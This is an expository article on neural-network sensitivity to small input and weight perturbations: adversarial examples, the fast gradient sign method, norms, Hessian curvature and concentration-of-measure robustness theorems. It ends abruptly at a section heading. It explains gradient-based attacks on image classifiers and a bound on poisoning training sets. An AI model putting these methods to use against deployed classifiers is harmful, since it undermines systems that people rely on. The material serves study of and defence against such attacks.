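# How sensitive neural networks are to small changes in their inputs and weights

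## What it means for a network to be sensitive

A neural network is a function that combines input data, such as the pixels of an image, with its weights, the numbers set during training, to produce an output. Its sensitivity is how much that output changes when the data or the weights change slightly. This depends far more on which change is made than on the size of the change. Most small changes barely affect the output, but a few of the same size can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. This matters to anyone who attacks or defends a classifier, and also to anyone who trains a network, because training is a long series of small changes to the weights.

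### The 2013 discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described a way to make an image classifier misclassify almost any picture. They started from an image x that the network classified correctly, picked a wrong class, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network assign that class to x + r while keeping every pixel within its valid range. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so they used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that keeps each variable within bounds, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's error with respect to the wrong class. They adjusted the weighting until they found a small r that produced the wrong class.

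They ran the search on AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet image-recognition contest the year before. After the changes, AlexNet labelled photographs of unrelated things "ostrich". The altered photographs looked the same as the originals to a person. Over 64 examples, the root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

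The result surprised people because these networks did well on new photographs, which seemed to imply that they would also give the same answer when a familiar photograph changed slightly. The same altered image often fooled a second network with a different architecture, or one trained on a different part of the data, so the errors were not an accident of one training run. Linear classifiers have the same problem, though many readers took it to be a defect of deep networks in particular. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out this weakness of linear classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and based their explanation on it.

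Szegedy and colleagues found that a network classifying MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was far more sensitive to changes chosen to cause errors than to random noise. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, the digits became hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The chosen changes reduced accuracy to zero with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06.

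Researchers now call such an altered input an adversarial example. More than a decade of work has not eliminated them. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that neural networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

### A function with two gradients

We write the network as f(x, θ), where x is an input with d coordinates and θ is the list of all weights. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. For a 224 × 224 colour image, d = 150,528. Language models have several billion weights, and the examples below use seven billion.

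A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. To turn the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities, the network exponentiates each one and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the probability of class k is exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and the predicted class changes when a different logit becomes the largest. The loss L is a single number that measures how wrong the output is, usually the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class.

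The loss has a gradient, a vector of first derivatives, with respect to each of its arguments. Training lowers the loss by moving the weights against the gradient with respect to θ, and an attacker raises it by moving the pixels along the gradient with respect to x. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* stresses that both rely on the same property, so a network that can be trained with gradients can also be attacked with them.

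### Measures of size

"Small" needs a measure. For a perturbation δ, a change added to an input or to the weights, three are common:

- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²).
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single coordinate in absolute value.
- The per-pixel distortion is the mean squared change per coordinate, that is, the squared ℓ2 length divided by d. (The figures of 0.0065 and 0.06 above are square roots of this quantity.)

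Which of two changes is larger can depend on the measure. For example, in a CIFAR-10 image with values from 0 to 1, perturbation A shifts all 3,072 coordinates by 8/255, the ℓ∞ limit that Salvatore and colleagues describe as the most common for CIFAR. Perturbation B changes only one coordinate, from 0 to 1.

| | A: every coordinate by 8/255 | B: one coordinate by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm | 1.74 | 1 |
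| ℓ∞ norm | 0.031 | 1 |
| Per-pixel distortion | 0.00098 | 0.00033 |

A has the greater length, but B's largest coordinate is 32 times A's. The per-pixel distortion and the ℓ2 norm always rank changes to a single image in the same order, but their rankings can differ across image sizes. A shift of 8/255 everywhere has an ℓ2 length of 12.2 on a 224 by 224 image, seven times its length on a CIFAR-10 image, although the per-pixel distortion is the same. A claim that larger images are easier or harder to attack therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was held fixed.

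*Ironing Out the Squiggles* puts the typical ℓ2 distance between two 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photographs at about 130. At that image size, the average "ostrich" change would have a length of about 2.5.

### Random and worst-case perturbations

A random perturbation is drawn without regard to the network, usually from a Gaussian distribution. The worst-case perturbation of size ε raises the loss, or changes the output, more than any other perturbation no larger than ε. For a deep network, the true worst case is usually infeasible to compute, so researchers use the worst perturbation found by an attack algorithm. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack within a size limit. A measured value is therefore an upper bound, since a better attack might lower it.

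Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured sensitivity to adversarial and random changes on the same images. They trained a small convolutional network on each of the 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10. For every correctly classified image, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moved the image along it until the network's answer changed. This worked on more than 80% of the images in the vast majority of pairs, and the average length of the change on test images was between 0.35 and 1.47, depending on the pair. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations around each image they could attack. When these were the same length as the attack, no more than 0.26% of the test images in any pair changed class under even one of them. At five times that length, the figure was typically still below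 5%.

A classifier can be called deterministically unstable if a small destabilising change exists, and probabilistically stable if random sampling is very unlikely to find that change. Because a classifier can be both, testing it with random noise reveals little about the worst case.

### The Lipschitz constant and the Hessian

The Lipschitz constant bounds how sensitive a function is to changes in its input. It is the smallest number K for which ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖ holds for every pair of inputs, or the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. When layers are applied in sequence, the constant of the whole is at most the product of the layers' constants. Szegedy and colleagues computed such bounds for AlexNet and got values between 2.75 and 11 for its eight layers, which multiply to roughly 800,000. A small bound would rule out adversarial examples, but one this large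 doesn't show whether they exist, because the network may never come close to it on any input.

For the weights, the usual picture is the loss landscape: the training loss as a function of all the weights, with the data held fixed. It is a surface over billions of dimensions, with height equal to the loss. Near a point θ, and for a small change δ, a second-order expansion gives

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

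where g is the gradient and H the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. Each eigenvector of H is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue λ is the curvature in that direction. At a minimum, where g is zero, a move of length s along the eigenvector raises the loss by about λs²/2. The largest eigenvalue goes by the name of sharpness. A landscape can be very steep along a handful of directions and almost flat along all the others, so here too a random change and a chosen one of equal length may have very different effects.

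### Three facts about high dimensions

Much of the gap between random and chosen changes comes from geometry that has nothing to do with neural networks.

**A Gaussian vector has a nearly fixed length.** If the d coordinates of δ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, each squared coordinate averages σ². The squared length therefore averages dσ², and the length is close to σ√d. The squared length has a standard deviation of σ²√(2d), so the length itself varies by only about 0.7σ, whatever the dimension. The length is about 55σ on a CIFAR-10 image, 388σ on a 224 by 224 image and 84,000σ on seven billion weights. This is a simple case of concentration of measure. In so many dimensions, even noise that looks faint is long. With σ = 0.1, noise on a CIFAR-10 image has length 5.5, three times that of perturbation A in the table above.

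**A random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one.** Take a fixed unit vector v and a random unit vector u in d dimensions. All directions are equally likely for u, so we can rotate the axes until v lies along the first one. The cosine of the angle between u and v is then the first coordinate of u. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size. This is 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image, which puts the angle within about one degree of perpendicular, and 0.0026 for the larger image. For seven billion weights it is 0.000012, which puts the angle within a thousandth of a degree of perpendicular.

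A random change's component along a fixed direction is its length times the cosine of the angle between them, or about 1/√d of its length. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a length of about σ√d, so its component is about σ. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise is about 55σ long but moves the image only about σ towards any target chosen in advance. A random change typically has to be √d times longer than a change made directly along a given direction to move as far that way, which is 55 times longer for CIFAR-10, 388 times for the larger image and about 84,000 times for the weights.

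These facts explain much of what Sutton and colleagues found, but not why random perturbations changed the classification of some images. Suppose the boundary between two classes were flat and lay exactly at the distance of the attack. A random perturbation five times as long as the attack would cross it only if its component in the attack's direction were 11 times larger than usual, which would not happen in 2,000 draws or any feasible number. So either the boundaries curve, or there were shorter ways across than the one the attack took. The attack follows a single gradient direction, so its length is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

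### How a computer stores a number

Computers store weights with limited precision, in floating-point formats that represent each number by a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, like scientific notation in base 2. *ZipCCL* (2026), a paper on compressing the data that processors exchange during training, gives the value of a BF16 number as (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.mantissa. The number of exponent bits determines the range, and the number of mantissa bits determines the resolution, which is the gap between neighbouring values relative to their size.

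| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap just above 1 | Largest relative rounding change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 | 0.000006% |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 | 0.05% |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 | 0.4% |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between range and precision. FP16's precision is eight times finer than BF16's, but a value above 65,504 becomes infinite, and values below about 0.00006 lose precision. BF16 has the range of FP32, which makes it more resistant to overflow and underflow. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) gives this resistance as the main reason BF16 is widely used in large-scale training.

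Rounding a network's weights perturbs them. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) reports that converting Aurora, a weather-prediction network, from FP32 to BF16 changes its weights by 0.14% on average. Rounding is not strictly random, but it doesn't take the loss into account, so its effect should probably be more like that of a random change than that of a change chosen for its effect on the loss.

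### Precision in training

A basic training step replaces θ by θ − ηg, where g is an estimate of the gradient and η, the learning rate, scales the step. The question of how precise training must be can mean three separate things.

Step length is how far the weights move. A step that is too long for the curvature of the loss landscape overshoots and can raise the loss, even if its direction is right.

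Step direction is the angle between the step and the true downhill direction for all the training data. The angle is never zero, because training normally estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and evolution strategies estimate it from the rewards measured after random weight changes. The baseline for comparison is a random direction, whose cosine with the true direction is around 0.00001 in seven billion dimensions. An estimate with a cosine of 0.01 would be almost perpendicular to the true direction but still a thousand times better aligned with it than a random direction.

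Numerical resolution is how finely the computer can record the result. Near 0.02, an ordinary size for a weight, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.00012 apart, so a correct update of 0.00001 is lost to rounding and the stored weight doesn't change. In FP16, where the gap is 0.000015, the same update moves the weight by one whole gap, which is about 50% too far. FP32 records the update almost exactly. *ZipCCL* reports that training systems that otherwise run in BF16 commonly use FP32 for weight updates.

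## Exact calculations in linear and quadratic models

Two models are simple enough to solve by hand: a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and a training loss that is a quadratic function of the weights. A neural network's scores are close to a weighted sum when its input changes very little, and its loss is close to a quadratic when its weights change very little. The formulas from these models therefore give a first estimate of how much more a chosen change can affect the network's scores or loss than a random one.

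### A weighted sum of pixels

Let the score be s(x) = w·x + b, with one weight for each of the d coordinates of x. The classifier picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. A perturbation δ shifts the score by w·δ = w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d, which does not depend on x.

Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε, which is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm. The term wᵢδᵢ can't exceed ε|wᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ is ε with the same sign as wᵢ. The largest possible shift is therefore

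ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values.

Suppose every coordinate again changes by ε, but a separate coin toss decides each sign. The terms are as large as before, but the positive and negative ones mostly cancel, and their sum has mean zero. Because the terms are independent, their variances add up to ε²(w₁² + … + w_d²). The typical shift is the square root of this, ε‖w‖₂.

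Choosing the signs thus multiplies the shift by ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This ratio is 1 if only one weight is nonzero and √d if all weights have the same magnitude. Gaussian weights with standard deviation τ have an average magnitude of τ√(2/π), so ‖w‖₁ is about dτ√(2/π), ‖w‖₂ is about τ√d, and the ratio is about √(2d/π). That is 44 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 310 for a 224 by 224 image. In *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, Ribeiro and Schön (2022) found a similar ratio when they projected vectors onto random subspaces, as fitting a linear model to random data does. Their simulations gave about 0.8√d, compared with 0.798√d for Gaussian weights.

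If the limit is on the ℓ2 norm instead, the most effective change of length r points along w and shifts the score by r‖w‖₂. A random change of the same length typically has a component of only about r/√d along w, so the most effective change shifts the score about √d times as much, whatever the weights are. For the larger image, √d is 388.

The same gap appears in the lengths of the changes needed to flip the answer. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) compared an image's distance from the boundary with the length of the longest random change that flips the answer no more than a chosen fraction of the time. They proved that, for a fraction of 1% and any linear classifier, the random change is between about 0.31√d and 1.07√d times as long as the distance. A Gaussian approximation puts the ratio at about √d/2.33, or 0.43√d,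 because the component along w of a random change of length r is approximately r/√d times a standard Gaussian number, which exceeds 2.33 in 1% of draws.

Fawzi and colleagues also measured the two lengths for a linear support vector machine trained to tell handwritten 4s from 5s in MNIST images scaled to length 1. The images have 784 pixels, so the approximation predicts a factor of 0.43 × √784 ≈ 12. On average, the chosen change needed a length of 0.08 and the random one 0.97, 12 times as long. The factor was 11 for a classifier with a quadratic boundary and about 10 for one with a cubic boundary.

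### The linear explanation

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that this arithmetic is the main cause of adversarial examples in deep networks. Others had speculated that the cause was extreme nonlinearity. If the weights have an average magnitude m, the chosen signs shift the score by εmd. This shift grows with the number of pixels even if ε stays the same, so changes too small to see can together shift the score by a large amount. They called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message in a picture.

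Their case that deep networks behave this way rested on how people design them. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, because nearly linear parts are easier to train. If a network is close to linear around an image, the gradient of the loss takes the place of w. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

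The attack needs one gradient computation per image, while the search that Szegedy and colleagues used a year earlier solves an optimisation problem for each image. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the attack finds the true worst-case perturbation.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
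| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Softmax regression is the linear classifier for more than two classes, and a maxout network consists of units that each output the largest of several linear functions. The logistic regression had an error rate of 1.6% before the attack. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so people can see the change but can still read the digits. The paper also demonstrates the attack on GoogLeNet, a network for ImageNet photographs, with an ε of 0.007, which is about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store.

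Two further observations supported the explanation. As Goodfellow and his co-authors increased ε along the attack direction, the maxout network's logits rose or fell in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε. The errors therefore fill broad regions rather than isolated points. The explanation also accounts for attacks that carry over from one network to another, since networks that learn similar weights have similar worst directions. When the maxout network and the softmax regression both misclassified an attacked image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The rate was 54.3% for the maxout network and a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near a stored point and are far from linear.

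They also trained maxout networks on images with random noise, adding or subtracting ε at each pixel. These networks still misclassified 86.2% of attacked images, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training. This small improvement is expected because the random changes mostly cancel in the sum, so the noise hardly ever moved a training image far in the direction that the attack uses.

### The objection of Tanay and Griffin

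How much the shift matters depends on the size of the score it has to overcome. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) pointed out that the score, w·x, is also a sum over d coordinates. If weights and pixels keep the same distributions as d grows, the score and the attacker's shift both grow in proportion to d, so the ratio between them stays the same.

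Duplicating an image's pixels gives an exact example of this. We copy every pixel k times, give each copy the weight of the original, and multiply b by k. The table shows the effect on an image with score s.

| | Original image | Every pixel copied k times |
|---|---|---|
| Score | s | k · s |
| Shift with chosen signs | ε‖w‖₁ | k · ε‖w‖₁ |
| Typical shift with random signs | ε‖w‖₂ | √k · ε‖w‖₂ |
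| ε needed to change the answer | \|s\|/‖w‖₁ | \|s\|/‖w‖₁ |

With k = 49, the image has 49 times as many coordinates, but the attacker needs exactly the same ε as before. The advantage of chosen signs over random ones grows sevenfold only because the effect of random noise, relative to the score, is one-seventh as large. The √d ratio therefore explains why random noise has little effect, but it doesn't explain why a small chosen change has a large one, which depends on how large the scores are compared with ‖w‖₁.

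Tanay and Griffin ran nearly this experiment. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, added a little noise to both versions, and trained a linear support vector machine on each. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, the researchers had to make a change of length 4.6 to the small images and 31 to the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

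They also constructed a classification problem with 10,000-pixel images and no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gave weights near zero to the left half and equal weights to the right. With those equal weights set to 1, each image's score is 2,500 from the boundary, and an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 can shift the score by only 157. To cross the boundary, the attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person would then also place the image between the two classes.

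The separation between the classes therefore limits how robust a linear classifier can be. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if the two classes are equally common, b is zero and the classifier makes no errors, the average distance to the boundary can't exceed half the distance between the classes' mean images. In one of their constructed tasks, the average distance to the boundary stays at 0.1 for every d, while the length of the random noise the classifier tolerates grows with d. At d = 2,500, the tolerated noise is at least 15 times as long as the chosen change.

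#### When extra dimensions do harm

The objection assumes that the classifier treats all copies of a pixel alike, and nothing in the data forces it to. Take two copies of each pixel and give them the weights wᵢ/2 + cᵢ and wᵢ/2 − cᵢ. On any image whose copies agree, cᵢ cancels and the score is the same as before, so accuracy doesn't change. An attacker can move the two copies in opposite directions, however, and the largest shift per pixel becomes

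ε(|wᵢ/2 + cᵢ| + |wᵢ/2 − cᵢ|) = ε · max(|wᵢ|, 2|cᵢ|).

With wᵢ = 0.01 and cᵢ = 0.05 for every i, the attacker needs only a tenth of the original ε. Ordinary gradient descent would never correct this, because both copies always hold the same value and so their weights receive the same gradient. Any difference between the random starting weights survives training unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it.

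Tanay and Griffin call the general mechanism boundary tilting. Neighbouring pixels in real images are seldom exact copies, but they are similar, so images hardly vary in some directions. A boundary can tilt far towards such a direction and still classify almost all images as before, while coming much closer to each of them. In their example, the data's variance in one direction is a millionth of its variance in another, and the boundary tilts from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction. This reclassifies 0.2% of the images and reduces the distance from a typical image to the boundary to about a sixth of its original value (cos 81° / cos 9°).

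The effect of a small input change also depends on how the inputs are scaled. Suppose a model predicts a number y by averaging m noisy readings, each equal to y plus independent noise. Its error falls as m grows, but an attacker who can change each reading by ε can shift the average by ε, whatever m is. Ribeiro and Schön analyse the same problem with every reading divided by √m, which keeps the total length of the input constant. The weights must then be √m times larger to compensate, so the attacker can shift the prediction by ε√m. As m grows, the worst-case error increases without limit while the ordinary error goes to zero, because ε stays fixed while the readings shrink. Photographs are closer to the unscaled version, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 at any resolution.

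Sutton and colleagues use the constant-length convention in a model that is accurate and resistant to noise but also fragile. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, and the two centres are 0.1 apart, so in three dimensions the classes would overlap almost completely. In 150,528 dimensions, nearly every point of a ball lies within 0.01 of the plane through its centre, perpendicular to the line between the centres. A boundary midway between the centres therefore separates the classes almost perfectly, but moving a typical point about 0.05 towards the boundary takes it across. For random changes of up to 50 times that length, they bound the chance of a wrong answer below one in a million.

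Adding features can thus help or harm, even within a single family of models. In another simulation, Ribeiro and Schön fitted the linear model whose weights have the smallest ℓ2 norm among those that match the training data, and rescaled the inputs as they added features. The ordinary test error kept falling. The model became more robust to attacks of limited ℓ2 norm because the ℓ2 norm of its weights shrank. Their ℓ1 norm did not shrink, so the model became less robust to attacks of limited ℓ∞ norm. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) also gives an example in which more features make such a model more robust, and notes that the literature has many examples of the opposite.

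### A quadratic loss

For changes to the weights, the starting point is the second-order expansion of the loss. At a minimum its gradient term, g·δ, is zero, which leaves the Hessian term ½ δᵀHδ, a sum of products ½Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ over all pairs of weights. Let δ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each of P weights. For two different weights, δᵢδⱼ averages zero, and for the same weight it averages σ². Only the diagonal of H contributes to the mean change in the loss, which is

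½σ²(H₁₁ + H₂₂ + … + H_PP) = ½σ² tr(H).

The sum of the diagonal entries, called the trace, equals the sum of the eigenvalues.

If δ has components c₁, c₂, … along the eigenvectors of H, the loss changes by ½(λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …). When δ has length ρ, the squares of the components add up to ρ². The worst-case change is therefore ½ρ²λ_max, which occurs when δ lies entirely along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

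Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each of the P weights has a squared length of about Pσ², and noise of length ρ raises the loss on average by ½ρ² times the average eigenvalue. A change of the same length chosen to raise the loss most has a larger effect by a factor of λ_max divided by the average eigenvalue. This factor depends on how the eigenvalues are distributed, and ranges from 1 when they are all equal to P when one is positive and the rest are zero.

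A hypothetical network has a billion weights, with 100 eigenvalues of 50 and all others equal to 0.000001. Random noise with σ = 0.001 added to each weight forms a vector of length about 32.

| | Number of directions | Curvature in each | Length of the noise within them | Mean rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 100 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Flat | 999,999,900 | 0.000001 | 31.6 | 0.0005 |

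The noise raises the loss by 0.003 on average, and 100 sharp directions out of a billion account for five sixths of that. The increase varies little between draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.00035. A step along one sharp direction also raises the loss by 0.003 when ½ρ² × 50 = 0.003, which gives a length of about 0.011, nearly 2,900 times shorter than the noise. The noise is so much longer because its component within the sharp directions has a length of only 0.01, and almost all the rest lies in directions where the loss barely changes.

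The trace alone does not show the sharp directions. If all billion eigenvalues were 0.000006, the trace and the effect of the noise would be the same, but a step in a chosen direction would have to be as long as the noise to do equal damage. We need measurements on trained networks to tell which spectrum is realistic. The largest eigenvalue also limits how long a training step can be.

Away from a minimum, the term g·δ is no longer zero in general, and its effect can be calculated as in the linear model. A step of length ρ along the gradient changes the loss by ρ‖g‖, while random noise of the same length typically changes it by ρ‖g‖/√P. If the gradient in the example has length 0.1, a step of 0.011 along it changes the loss by 0.0011 through this term. The noise is nearly 2,900 times longer but changes the loss by only about 0.0001 through the same term, up or down, while the curvature still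 adds 0.003. Adding random noise to the weights therefore mainly measures the curvature of the loss and gives little information about its slope.

### What the two models share, and where they fail

A change affects the linear score only through its component along w, while the quadratic loss is most sensitive to components along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A change chosen for maximum effect lies entirely in these directions, whereas a random change is spread over all directions. On average, random noise leaves the linear score unchanged but raises the quadratic loss at a minimum. Many small eigenvalues together can account for most of that increase.

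The linear model holds as long as the gradient stays roughly constant along the change, which some theorems establish for networks with random weights. In a linear model, the first gradient step already points in the best direction, so an attack would gain nothing by recomputing the gradient after each of many small steps. On trained networks, however, such attacks work better than single-step ones. Salvatore and colleagues take this as a sign that local nonlinearity matters, and they report that researchers still haven't agreed on why adversarial examples exist. The linear explanation is therefore best read as explaining the gap between random and chosen changes. It also provides a fast attack that works well enough to show that networks are partly linear.

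*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) gives bounds for nonlinear classifiers that depend on how strongly the decision boundary curves. If the boundary curves little enough, the classifier resists random noise much as a linear one does, and the √d ratio still roughly holds. The bounds also cover attackers who choose the best change within a random subspace. For a linear score, a random subspace of m dimensions contains about √(m/d) of the length of w, so such an attacker needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as one with a free choice. On a 224 by 224 image, this factor is about 388 for a single random direction and 12 for a subspace spanned by 1,000 random directions.

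The quadratic model fails when H changes along the way. According to the formula, moving 32 along a sharp direction in the invented network would raise the loss by 25,000, but a language model that guessed evenly among 50,000 words would have a loss of only 10.8, so the quadratic is unreliable at that distance. The estimate for random noise is also less reliable than the one for the chosen step, because it assumes that the curvature stays the same over a distance of 32 rather than 0.011.

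## Theorems that apply to any classifier

From 2018 onwards, several groups proved limits on robustness that hold for every classifier, whatever its architecture or training. A calculation for one kind of classifier can't establish such limits, because a better classifier might be more robust. The theorems make assumptions about the data instead of the classifier, so their relevance to neural networks depends on whether real images meet those assumptions.

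### Concentration on a sphere

Take all the points at distance 1 from the origin in d dimensions, each equally likely. A random point's component along any fixed direction is only about 1/√d, so nearly all points lie close to the equator, whichever direction serves as the pole. Now take the northern half of the sphere and add every point within a distance ε of it, measured along the surface. In three dimensions, with ε = 0.1 (about 6 degrees), the enlarged region covers 55% of the sphere. In 3,072 dimensions, it misses less than one part in seven million. The general bound on the share it misses, which Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, take from the geometry literature, is

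√(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

Paul Lévy showed that, of all regions covering at least half of a sphere, the half-sphere grows the least when every point within a given distance is added to it. So any region that covers half of the sphere, even in a million scattered pieces, also comes within 0.1 of almost every point. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all points lie close to any set that holds a substantial share of the probability.

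### From a few errors to errors near most points

An accurate classifier's errors cover much less than half of the space, so the argument needs one more step. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves this step for any distribution that concentrates. The paper defines α(b) as the largest share of the probability that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half of the probability.

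Let E be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and choose a distance b₁ for which α(b₁) is smaller than the error rate. Suppose that the set S of inputs farther than b₁ from every point of E had probability at least one half. Then all but at most α(b₁) of the probability would lie within b₁ of S. Since E has probability greater than α(b₁), some point of E would lie within b₁ of S, which contradicts the definition of S. So more than half of the probability lies within b₁ of E. The definition of α therefore applies to this enlarged set, and for any further distance b₂, all but at most α(b₂) of the probability lies within b₁ + b₂ of E.

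On the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, with an error rate of 1%, the bound above gives b₁ = 0.052. If we double that distance, 99% of all points are within about 0.10 of an error. By comparison, two random points are typically 1.57 apart along the surface. The argument doesn't depend on where the errors are or how the classifier came to make them.

Mahloujifar and colleagues list many distributions with the same behaviour, including Gaussian vectors, uniform points in a cube, random permutations, and lists of independent values where distance is the number of values that differ. If the pixels of a black-and-white image were independent, an attacker facing a classifier with a 1% error rate could reach an error from 99% of images by changing at most 85 of 784 pixels (11%), or at most 680 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image (1.4%).

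The same formula applies to training sets, because a training set is also a list of independent values. Suppose a deterministic learning algorithm would misclassify a particular test image after 1% of all possible draws of 50,000 training examples. An attacker who sees the whole training set can raise that share to 99% by replacing at most 679 examples with other correctly labelled ones.

These proofs show that a damaging change exists but not how to find it. When inputs are lists of independent values, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find such a change in polynomial time, so classifiers of these inputs cannot generally rely on damaging changes being hard to compute.

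### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The definition of error differs between theorems. Let f(x) be the predicted class of an input x, c(x) its true class, and x′ the altered version of x. The names in the table follow *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026).

| Name | Condition | Meaning | Main theorem by |
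|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | The answer changes | Fawzi |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The answer is wrong by the altered input's own true label | Gilmer, Mahloujifar |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | The answer is wrong by the original's label | Shafahi |

If the classifier is right about x and the change is too small to alter the true class, the three conditions are equivalent. They differ for a perfect classifier, which has no error region and so no adversarial examples under the second definition. It still has some under the other two, because a small change can move an input across a nearby true border between two classes. The classifier's new answer is then correct, so calling it a failure is questionable. A theorem that covers perfect classifiers may therefore apply to changes that really do turn one class into another. Mahloujifar and colleagues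 also prove a version of their result for prediction change.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task in which the true label is always known. One class is a sphere of radius 1 and the other a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. If a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error on it is at most about

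Φ⁻¹(p)/√d.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. The worst case for an attacker is a classifier whose errors all lie in a cap around one pole. In high dimensions, even a cap covering 1% of the sphere reaches almost to the equator, and most points lie near the equator.

In 500 dimensions, the limit on the distance is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 only slightly more than doubles the limit.

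Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new points. They then searched for errors by gradient steps that stayed on the sphere, so the true label could not change. The search typically found an error 0.18 away from its starting point on the inner sphere. By comparison, no two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were closer than 1.25. The search found no errors when they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions.

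They also trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes, and measured the error rate and the average distance to the nearest error at several stages of training. The distances were always close to the theoretical limit for the error rate, even for an eight-layer network with 29 million weights. On this task, making the networks much more robust would therefore have required making them more accurate.

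One of the three designs computes a weighted sum of squares, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, it separated the two spheres completely and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, the ellipsoid cut into one of the spheres along most of its 500 axes, but the estimated error rate was still no more than about 10⁻¹¹ because the deviations along different axes cancel at a typical point.

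The theorem does not carry over to handwritten digits. MNIST images vary far more in some directions than in others, whereas a sphere is the same in every direction. Gilmer and colleagues cut off one end of the data along a direction of large variation. The resulting set contains 1% of MNIST images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from an image. A convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Its error rate alone can't explain why the errors were so close, since a set containing 1% of the images can be five times as far away.

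### Images from a smooth generator

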